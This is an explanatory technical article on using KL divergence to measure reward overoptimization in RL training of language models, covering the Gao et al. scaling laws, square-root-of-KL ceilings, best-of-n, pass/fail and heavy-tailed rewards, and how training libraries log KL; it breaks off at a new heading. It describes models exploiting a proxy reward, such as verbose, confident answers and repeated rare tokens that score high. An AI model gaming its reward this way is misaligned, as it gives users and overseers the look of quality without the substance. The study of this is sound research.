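# KL divergence as a measure of optimization in long reinforcement learning runs

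## How reward overoptimization is plotted against KL divergence

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the last stages in training a large language model, when the model can already answer prompts. The model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy. During RL, the policy generates responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. The initial policy is the model before any of these adjustments.

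There is no exact score for most of what people want from a chatbot, so developers show people pairs of responses, record which they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. RL then trains the chatbot to increase the reward model's score. This score is a proxy reward that only partly matches people's judgement, and the RL algorithm cannot distinguish a response that people like from one that merely scores well.

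The true objective usually improves at first and then gets worse while the proxy score keeps rising, as Lambert describes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RL from human feedback. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model really has improved at the proxy, but the proxy doesn't fully match the true objective. His examples include verbose, confident responses that help nobody, and repeated rare tokens that happen to get high scores.

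Measuring overoptimization requires a second reward, called the gold reward, that represents what people really want. Overoptimization is the regime in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Plotting it also requires a horizontal axis that measures the amount of optimization. Training steps are a poor measure because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and batch size. They also don't apply to best-of-n sampling, a common alternative to RL in which the model produces n responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more optimization, but the weights never change, so there are no steps to count.

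### KL divergence

The measure that researchers settled on is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the trained policy and the initial one. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the initial policy's probability. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)], over responses y sampled from π,

and one averages the result over prompts as well. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

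Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The initial policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log-ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats. If the trained policy always answered A, the KL divergence would be log 2, or 0.693 nats.

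KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the average runs over responses from the initial policy instead of the trained one, the first case gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368, and the second gives infinity, because the trained policy never produces a response that the initial policy produces half the time. In the direction that the overoptimization literature uses, KL divergence grows relatively little when the trained policy abandons old responses and much more when it adopts new ones that the initial policy would almost never have produced.

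OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates the scale of KL divergence with a simple sampling procedure. Suppose we sample from the initial policy until a response lands in some chosen subset. The KL divergence of this procedure from the initial policy is the negative logarithm of the subset's probability. One nat therefore corresponds to restricting the model to a subset that holds about 37% of the initial policy's probability, 6.9 nats to a one-in-a-thousand subset, and 10 nats to roughly one in 22,000.

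### The 2022 experiment

The curves that people now cite come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI plotted gold reward against KL for many reward models and fitted simple formulas to the results. Under Gao's LessWrong post on the paper, a reader asked why they had used KL, which is not a true distance, rather than something like episode count. The reply was that earlier work already measured RL this way, that KL limits how much the model's outputs can change, and that the study didn't need a true distance. This justification is modest and may not apply to KL figures from very different kinds of run.

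Human labels are expensive and noisy, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, in place of human labellers. Its output was their gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two smaller proxies that performed near chance. The policies were GPT-3 models of 1.2 billion and, in some experiments, 6 billion parameters, which had first learned to follow instructions from human-written demonstrations.

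They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and, separately, proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold reward to unit variance. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

One of their sample prompts is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the proxy, a model of 12 million parameters, picks "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picks a sentence about a tornado full of debris, which has a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picks a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score can therefore recover on a single question, and the smooth rise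 and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

### The two laws and where they peak

Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL from the initial policy, and drew their plots on a square-root scale. For best-of-n they found

R = d(α − βd),

and for RL

R = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gold reward and α and β are constants that one fits for each proxy. Both constants depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it saw. For best-of-n both change smoothly as the proxy grows. For RL the team could hold α fixed across all proxy sizes and let only β vary, with larger proxies having smaller β. Results for data size were less clean: below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance, and above that more data gave higher gold scores, but α and β followed no tidy trend. The proxy reward itself grew roughly in line with d at high KL, though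 the team found no formula for it that satisfied them.

The peak of each curve follows from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. (The caption on the team's plot of maximum gold scores gives α/2β, which by their own formula is the position of the peak and not its height.) For RL the slope is α − β − β log d, which vanishes at

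d = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting this d into the RL law gives a peak height of β times d. After the peak, the gold reward falls back to its starting level at twice the peak's d for best-of-n and at e ≈ 2.72 times the peak's d for RL. Since KL is d squared, this happens at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for RL.

Some made-up coefficients show how differently the two curves behave. Take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes an n of about 150, and the gold reward there is 0.8. By 16 nats it would be back to zero, but reaching 16 nats would take an n of about 24 million. For RL take α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. Then d = exp(2) = 7.39 at the peak, which is 54.6 nats:

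| KL from the initial policy (nats) | d | Gold reward, R = d(0.6 − 0.2 log d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02 |

The RL peak is very sensitive to the coefficients because it depends exponentially on their ratio, α/β. Raising β by 10%, to 0.22, moves the peak from 54.6 nats to 31.6. The same percentage increase in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 4 nats to 3.3. The KL from an RL run is therefore of little use for judging whether the gold reward has peaked without good estimates of α and β for that proxy.

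The RL law cannot be right near zero. As Gao and colleagues point out, the term −β log d grows without limit as d shrinks, so the curve has infinite slope at the origin. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope, but it extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d also gives a finite slope, but it needs an extra parameter, and the best fits had very small exponents, at which a power law is nearly a logarithm. They kept the logarithm because it fitted the data. The infinite slope is probably harmless for long runs, which spend little time near the origin.

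The team also offered an interpretation of the two coefficients, which the laws do not depend on: α reflects the loss to noise in the proxy, and β reflects the proxy's failure on responses unlike those it was trained on. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it would waste some effort on noise, but the expected gold reward would still rise linearly with the proxy. They therefore think the fall in gold reward comes mostly from the proxy failing on unfamiliar responses. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A reader of the LessWrong post doubted that the two effects separate so neatly, and the reply conceded that beyond the simple noise case the division "is a bit blurry".

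### How well the laws predict

Many formulas with two free constants will fit a curve that rises and falls, so predicting new data is a better test. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula held. The prediction covered a fairly short range, since the formula depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence, which only increased from about 2.4 to 3.2.

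The evidence for the RL formula is weaker. The team fitted its constants on the low-KL part of each curve and checked them against the rest, but they had chosen the formula itself after trying candidates on all of their scaling curves.

Developers often add a KL penalty to the RL training objective, which subtracts a multiple of the KL from the reward to keep the policy near where it started. Gao and colleagues set this penalty to zero in every RL run except one set, in which they varied it. The published RL curves therefore already describe unpenalized training, so the lack of a penalty is no reason to expect a long run to depart from them.

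Later work has applied the RL formula to other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or new samples. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to the task of summarizing Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the KL constraint. Since there was no reward model, their gold measure was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, and the RL formula fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

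However, a quadratic in d fit about as well, and a quadratic in d is the best-of-n law apart from a constant term. I take this as decent support for putting the square root of KL on the axis, but very little support for the logarithm in the RL formula. The fit can also only hold over a limited range, because the RL formula falls without limit and a win rate cannot go below zero. Rafailov and colleagues got a similar hump when they approximated KL in the opposite direction.

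The newest study on this axis uses larger models but covers a narrower range of KL. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to measure the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not pinned down. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. The plain logarithm fit that proxy almost equally well, with an R² of 0.990. Their largest n was 8,192, or about 8 nats. They also tried an idealized form of KL-penalized RL, but they computed it by reweighting the same 8,192 responses per prompt, which caps the KL at 9 nats. They did not train a policy and name that as future work.

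### From these curves to a long run

The responses behind the original RL curves were probably at most 256 tokens long. The hyperparameter table in the appendix of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists 256 RL timesteps per rollout, and in RL on a language model a timestep is normally one token. The paper does not define "timesteps per rollout", though, and a PPO rollout can also be a fixed-length slice of experience that does not line up with single responses. The sample answers to the riddle are all under about fifty words, which is consistent with a 256-token limit. Rafailov and colleagues capped their summaries at 512 tokens.

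A model trained to reason at length can produce responses of several thousand tokens. Suppose such a training run reaches a KL of 400 nats from its initial policy. On the illustrative RL curve above, gold reward has fallen back to its initial value by that point. A developer might conclude that the run has badly overoptimized, or that the curve doesn't apply to a run of this kind.

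## Why reward rises with the square root of KL

Whether the published curves apply to a run at 400 nats depends partly on why reward followed the square root of KL. When rewards have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, provably no policy can gain more than a fixed multiple of √KL. The proof depends on the shape of that distribution, and the pass/fail rewards common in long runs follow a different curve.

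### KL as a budget

Researchers often state the training problem as finding the policy with the highest average reward among those whose KL from the initial policy is at most K nats. To raise its average reward, a policy has to make some responses more probable than they were. KL is the average, over the responses the policy produces, of the log of the ratio between each response's new and initial probabilities. A response that has become ten times as probable adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to this average each time the policy produces it, while one that has become less probable lowers the average. The best policy within the limit raises the probability of responses in line with their reward.

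*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) sets out the known solution, called exponential tilting. It multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(t·r), where r is the response's reward and t is a positive number, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger KL budget corresponds to a larger t. Two responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, because changing them would increase KL without raising the expected reward.

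Suppose the rewards of the initial policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting moves the whole bell curve up by tσ² and leaves its width unchanged. The KL between two bell curves of equal width is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. A gain of g therefore costs g²/2σ² nats, and turning this around gives

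g = σ√(2K).

A reward gain of one standard deviation requires 0.5 nats of KL, two require 2 nats, three require 4.5 and four require 8. Each step requires more KL than the last because responses with higher rewards were rarer before training.

### The proof that no policy does better

Aouad and colleagues prove that σ√(2K) is a ceiling for every policy when rewards are normal. They start from an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

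average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of exp(f) under π₀).

The right side minus the left side equals the KL between π and q, where q is the initial policy tilted by exp(f). The inequality holds because KL is never negative.

Now set f = t(r − μ). For normal rewards, the last term in the inequality is t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, including the one that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Each of the two terms then equals σ√(K/2), so they sum to σ√(2K).

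The proof uses the normal distribution only once, to evaluate the average of exp(t(r − μ)). The same bound holds for any reward where that average is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Statisticians call such a reward sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that its extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution's. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the √KL bound under this condition and shows that it carries over from the proxy reward to the gold reward with a loss that depends on the proxy's errors. Rewards confined to a fixed range are always sub-Gaussian. For rewards between 0 and R, the gain is at most R√(K/2) (Aminian, Shenfeld et al., 2025, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*).

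The σ in the ceiling is the spread of reward among responses to the same prompt, since a policy cannot choose its prompts. A reported KL is usually an average over prompts. The ceiling still holds for the average if σ is the same for every prompt, because the average of several numbers' square roots never exceeds the square root of their average. But a run whose KL is concentrated in a few prompts has a lower ceiling than its average KL suggests.

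At 400 nats the ceiling is 28σ. A normal distribution has probability roughly exp(−400) beyond that point, and a real reward model is unlikely to give sensible responses such scores. For a run of that size, the theorem mostly shows that something other than KL is limiting the reward.

### The same law for small changes

The square-root pattern appeared in experiments before these proofs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chatbots of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against learned reward models. The proxy reward rose in a roughly straight line when plotted against √KL. The lines for different sizes were roughly parallel when all the models trained against the same reward model.

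Their explanation is that, for a small change in policy, KL grows with the square of the change while reward changes linearly. KL is zero when the trained policy is identical to the initial one and positive otherwise, so its slope is zero at the initial policy. The initial policy has not been trained on this reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum, and almost any small change will raise or lower the reward in proportion to the size of the change.

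The argument can be made exact. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response y by 1 + εh(y), where ε is small and h averages to zero under the initial policy. The average reward then changes by ε times the covariance of r and h, and KL is about ε²/2 times the variance of h. Eliminating ε gives

gain ≈ ρσ√(2K),

where ρ is the correlation between h and the reward. When ρ is 1, the change in a response's probability depends only on its reward, and the formula matches the ceiling. For any other change, the gain is a fraction ρ of the ceiling.

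If a prompt has two equally likely responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, then σ is 0.5. Raising A's probability to 0.6 produces a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. The formula σ√(2·KL) gives a reward gain of 0.100, and the true gain is 0.1. Raising A's probability to 0.9 produces a KL divergence of 0.368 nats, and the formula gives 0.43, slightly above the true gain of 0.4.

The factor ρ may also explain why Gao and colleagues found that RL needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. RL can change a model's wording, length or format in ways that increase KL but not reward. At a correlation of 0.3, a given gain takes 11 times as much KL as the best possible policy would need.

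Bai and colleagues concluded that most of their training stayed in the region of small changes. This is a little surprising, because their KL typically ranged up to 100 nats. At 50 nats, a typical response from the policy is about exp(50) times as probable as it was at the start of training, which is a large change to the distribution over whole responses. Reward could have stayed linear in the square root of KL because the rewards were close to normally distributed, in which case the relation holds at any KL, or because the change was small at each token and only the total was large. Their experiments do not separate these explanations.

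They also guessed that the line is an upper bound on the reward RL can reach at a given KL. The later proofs support this for sub-Gaussian rewards, but the proven line has slope σ√2, which can be well above the slope of a particular run. Their second guess was that training only concentrates the model on things it could already do as long as reward stays linear in √KL, and that a departure from the line would mean new skills. They described this distinction as "subtle, perhaps ill-defined", and it has not been proved.

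### What best-of-n costs

Nobody has to estimate KL from samples in best-of-n, because a formula gives it. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and label each with its quantile u, the share of the initial policy's probability that lies below it. A single sample from the initial policy has a u that is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the sample with the largest of n such numbers. The chance that all n fall below u is uⁿ, so the winning quantile has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, where the initial policy has density 1. The KL is the average log-ratio of these densities:

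KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).

Under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average of log u is −1/n. So

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the rewards or the length of the responses. Always returning a response from the top 1/n would give a KL of log n. Best-of-n gives about one nat less because it misses the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

For n = 1,000, the KL is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. The ceiling at that KL is 3.44σ, and the expected maximum of 1,000 normal draws is about 3.24σ. The table compares the two for other values of n, again with normal rewards.

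| n | KL (nats) | Ceiling, σ√(2K) | Expected reward gain of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ |

Best-of-n achieves 92% to 95% of the largest reward gain possible at the same KL, so an RL run with that KL can do only slightly better on the reward that both optimize. If that reward is a proxy, the gold reward increases less.

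The formula assumes the quantile is continuous. A real model has a finite set of responses, and for some prompts one answer is so likely that n samples contain many copies of it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. In its simplest example, the model has two equally likely responses, so the true KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. But the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

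Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, a δ below about five in a billion therefore keeps the error below 0.01 nats. Long responses usually meet this condition easily, but short factual answers do not. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", tested on Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that uses the initial policy's probability for the response that best-of-n picked, and it stayed close to the true KL in their examples.

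The 2022 best-of-n curves use the formula with n as high as 60,000, and some of the prompts, like the riddle about the sponge, have short answers. Some of the plotted KL values are therefore probably too high. Beirami and colleagues call published curves of this kind conservative, because best-of-n reaches each reward at the plotted KL or less. For the same reason, the gold reward may peak at a slightly lower KL than the plots show.

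### A second limit from the amount of data

The ceiling σ√(2K) applies even to a policy that knows the gold reward exactly. Real training has only a proxy built from M comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues proved a second ceiling that depends on M. Their model has a large pool of possible responses with independent, normally distributed gold rewards. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, and the initial policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. They show that the gain is at most

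σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M works like best-of-n. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of these suit a particular prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so a policy can expect only average reward from them. At best, it can choose the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

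Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes close to this limit. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. A policy can then return the best of the roughly p√(2M) responses that suit the prompt. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large K and M this construction comes within a factor of √2 of the limit. The same growth holds when the labels are noisy, although the guaranteed gain at any finite M is smaller.

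They advise setting the KL budget near log(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the two halves of the theorem put the useful budget between 6.7 and 13.3 nats. Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats. Many RL runs reach a much larger KL, but a run at 50 nats has not necessarily overoptimized. The theorem assumes that KL is used in the best possible way, and RL can use much of its KL on changes unrelated to the reward.

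The theorem also predicts a plateau in gold reward where the experiments show a decline. Its proof uses the best possible proxy, which is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. On average, a policy that optimizes this proxy gets exactly the gold reward that the proxy predicts, so more optimization never lowers the expected gold reward. Trained reward models are worse proxies, and the theorem doesn't describe how they fail.

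The team's experiments from the previous section support the part of the law that concerns M. The comparisons used 1,000 prompts that people had typed into the chatbot comparison site LMArena, with 300 pairs of responses per prompt. The team increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, keeping the number of pairs per prompt fixed. For each proxy, they took the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. They then fitted a + b√(log M) to these values, using ten proxies in each setting.

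Across the three proxy sizes, the √(log M) fits had an R² between 0.970 and 0.992 with exact labels, and between 0.947 and 0.963 with realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.571 and 0.803 respectively for the smallest proxy. Growth in proportion to log M is harder to rule out. It fitted the two larger proxies significantly worse than the square root did when the labels were exact, but it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when they were noisy. Over the range tested, √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6, so its curve looks almost straight against log M. The data clearly show that extra comparisons bring slow, diminishing gains, but they are weaker evidence for the exact square root.

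None of this tests how K and M combine, because the team fitted peak reward against M alone and did not train a policy. They also checked whether gold scores were normally distributed, using 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The fits still held, so the law may not depend much on the scores being normal.

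### Pass/fail rewards

Many long runs use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Reaching the maximum reward requires only a finite KL. If the initial policy passes with probability p, filtering out its failing responses restricts it to a subset with probability p, which gives a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats, as explained earlier. A perfect score therefore requires 1.6 nats from a base pass rate of 20%, 4.6 from 1%, and 13.8 from one in a million.

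Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the filtered policy is the closest to the initial one among all policies that always pass. He also gives the smallest KL for any lower pass rate m:

m log(m/p) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − p)).

Raising the pass rate from 20% to 50% requires at least 0.22 nats of KL, and raising it to 90% requires at least 1.15. Near the starting point, the largest possible gain in pass rate grows with the square root of KL, as expected from the argument about small changes. The highest achievable pass rate reaches 100% at 1.6 nats, and further KL cannot increase the reward.

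The best-of-n formula fails here even when responses are long, because it assumes that no two responses have the same reward. With a 20% pass rate and random choice among ties, best-of-1,000 has a KL of 1.6 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

Suppose an RLVR run reaches 400 nats on problems that the initial policy solved 20% of the time. A perfect score requires only 1.6 nats, which is the KL from filtering the initial policy to keep only its correct responses. The other 398 or so come from changes that weren't needed for that score. Such changes are easy to make because many different policies pass every time. At one extreme, a policy always gives the same correct response. If that response has 1,000 tokens and the initial policy gave each one a probability of 0.8, the KL is 223 nats, but the score is the same as the filtered policy's.

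Dymetman argues that a weak KL penalty pushes training towards a concentrated policy. A network can easily learn to repeat one answer, but it may be unable to represent the filtered policy, which has to keep all passing answers in their original proportions. He tested this on strings of three symbols, with a checker that passes a string when its first and last symbols match. The trained model could see only the previous symbol when choosing the next one. The initial pass rate was about 35%, so the filtered policy would have a KL divergence of about 1 nat from the initial policy. As he weakened the penalty, the trained policy first put 97% of its probability on three strings and then more than 99% on a single one. The example is very small, and he presents the general claim as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

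The KL needed for a perfect score is also log(1/p) for each prompt separately, so calculating it from the average pass rate can give too low a figure. If half the prompts have a base pass rate of 39% and the other half 1%, the average is 20%, but a perfect score requires 2.8 nats on average, not the 1.6 nats needed if every prompt had a 20% pass rate. Even so, log(1/p) grows so slowly as p falls that very hard problems add only a few nats each.

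### Rewards with heavy tails

Reward can rise faster than the square root of KL when very high rewards are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance that a response's reward exceeds r is exp(−r). Tilting this distribution to raise the mean reward by g requires a KL divergence of g − log(1 + g) nats. This is about g²/2 for small gains, which gives the usual square-root law, but it is close to g for large gains, so reward then grows almost in proportion to KL. The table gives the largest possible gain for three kinds of reward, in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward.

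| KL (nats) | Normal | Exponential | Pass/fail, 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| 1.6 | 1.79 | 2.98 | 2.00 |
| 5.9 | 3.44 | 8.11 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 105 | 2.00 |

The pass/fail column starts higher than the normal column because the constant in the sub-Gaussian condition can be larger than the standard deviation. At a 20% pass rate, the constant is 0.47 and the standard deviation is 0.40.

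The square-root limit fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that its upper tail thins out more slowly than any exponential, as power laws do. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such a reward has a finite mean, then for any target reward and any KL above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that KL.

The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Those responses score at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which their probability went up. When the reward has a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t increases.

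For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ and c is 10. With t = 10,000, the new policy produces a response with reward above t once in 1,000 samples. Its average reward rises by 15, which is 17 standard deviations, and the KL is 0.02 nats. Raising t to 1,000,000 gives the same gain with a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed, a KL of 0.02 nats would allow a gain of only 0.2 standard deviations.

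If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and the gold reward is not, a policy like this can have an enormous proxy reward while its gold reward is no better than the initial policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. A KL near zero would then be no evidence that a run is safe from overoptimization. Their theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. They think reward and KL would more likely both keep growing. Pass/fail rewards can't have this problem because the score never exceeds 1.

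They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B. The scores looked close to normally distributed in most of these tests, but the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. They found none high enough to be a concern, though they could not search every possible string.

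Kwa and colleagues also prove that the gold reward keeps rising as the KL penalty shrinks if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, probably because the errors were not independent. Suppose the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exactly right except on responses within one standard deviation of the average, where its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of gold reward, but most responses with high proxy scores are middling ones with large positive errors. Responses that score above 1 on the proxy have an average gold reward of 0.74, while those above 3 average only 0.34. Even stronger selection favours the better end of the middling group, which raises the average again, but only towards 1. Kwa and colleagues say another possibility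 is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones they tested.

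## KL in very long outputs: totals and per-token averages

A total KL of 400 nats averages 2 nats per token over a 200-token answer, which is a drastic change, but 0.05 over 8,000 tokens of reasoning, which is a mild one. The published curves use the total over the whole response, which grows with length even if the KL per token stays the same.

### KL adds up over tokens

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging over responses from the trained policy gives the chain rule for KL:

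KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T], over responses sampled from π.

Here T is the response length, and KL_t is the KL between the two policies' distributions for token t, given the same preceding text. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for responses of varying length. The proof treats the end of a response as a special token that both policies repeat with certainty once it appears, so positions after the end add nothing to the KL.

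Each token's KL is averaged over preceding text sampled from the trained policy, so changes in contexts that this policy rarely reaches add little to the sequence KL. Suppose a response has two tokens, each either A or B, and the initial policy always gives both options probability 0.5. The trained policy chooses A as the first token with probability 0.9, which adds 0.368 nats to the KL. After an A, it still gives both options 0.5, but after a B, it again chooses A with probability 0.9. The second token therefore adds 0.368 nats only in the 10% of responses that start with B, or 0.037 nats on average, and the sequence KL is 0.405 nats.

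A KL of 0.01 nats is a small change to a single token, about the same as raising one of two equally likely options from 50% to 57%. The table shows what happens when every token changes by 0.01 nats. The last column uses the illustrative RL curve from the first section.

| Response length (tokens) | Sequence KL (nats) | d | Ceiling on reward gain, σ√(2K) | Illustrative gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
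| 256 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.3σ | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.5σ | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 14.1σ | 1.39, after the peak |

The illustrative curve peaks at 54.6 nats, which this policy would reach at about 5,500 tokens. The same change per token therefore puts short answers well before the peak and very long ones past it. At 100 nats, the ceiling of 14.1σ is too high to constrain anything. For pass/fail rewards, the general ceiling of √(K/2) exceeds 1 above 2 nats, so it is already useless at 256 tokens.

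### What training software records

Only the total KL per response, averaged over responses, belongs on the published axis. Training software may record an average per token instead, and its documentation is often vague about which. For example, *PPO Trainer*, the manual page for PPO in Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, defines `objective/kl` as the mean KL between the current policy and the reference policy, which could be a mean over tokens or over responses. A developer can get the total from another metric, `objective/non_score_reward`, which is the KL penalty: the penalty coefficient β times the per-token KL summed over the response. Dividing its absolute value by β gives the total KL.

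The same page lists `policy/approxkl_avg`, which is the KL between consecutive policies during training. It measures the size of a single update and can stay tiny throughout a run that ends hundreds of nats from the initial policy.

Many reasoning runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* defines `kl` as the average KL from the reference model, "calculated over generated completions". This wording is also ambiguous between a total per response and an average per token, although the page's loss formulas divide by the number of tokens, which suggests the latter. The documentation of Swift, another training library, has nearly the same definition. Both libraries log `kl` only when the penalty coefficient is nonzero. Hugging Face sets it to zero by default for GRPO, so a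 default run there doesn't record KL from the initial policy.

PyTorch's RL library also works per token. It can average the policy loss over all tokens in a batch, and it can optionally skip tokens whose estimated KL exceeds a threshold. That threshold applies to each token separately, so it does not cap the total KL of the response.

You can often tell from the size of a KL value whether it is a total or a per-token average. If a run with 5,000-token responses and large gains in accuracy reports a KL of 0.02, that is almost certainly a per-token average, because a total of 0.02 nats would mean that the policy had hardly changed.

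A logged per-token KL could also be averaged in either of two ways. Suppose a batch has a 100-token response with a log-ratio of 5 nats and a 9,900-token response with 50 nats, so the average total is 27.5 nats. Dividing the sum of 55 nats by all 10,000 tokens gives 0.0055 per token, and multiplying by the mean length of 5,000 gives back 27.5. Averaging within each response first gives 0.05 and 0.005, with a mean of 0.0275, and multiplying that by the mean length gives 138 nats, five times the actual average. The original GRPO loss averages within each response first, while DAPO, a popular later variant, divides by all the tokens in the group.

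### When the average misleads

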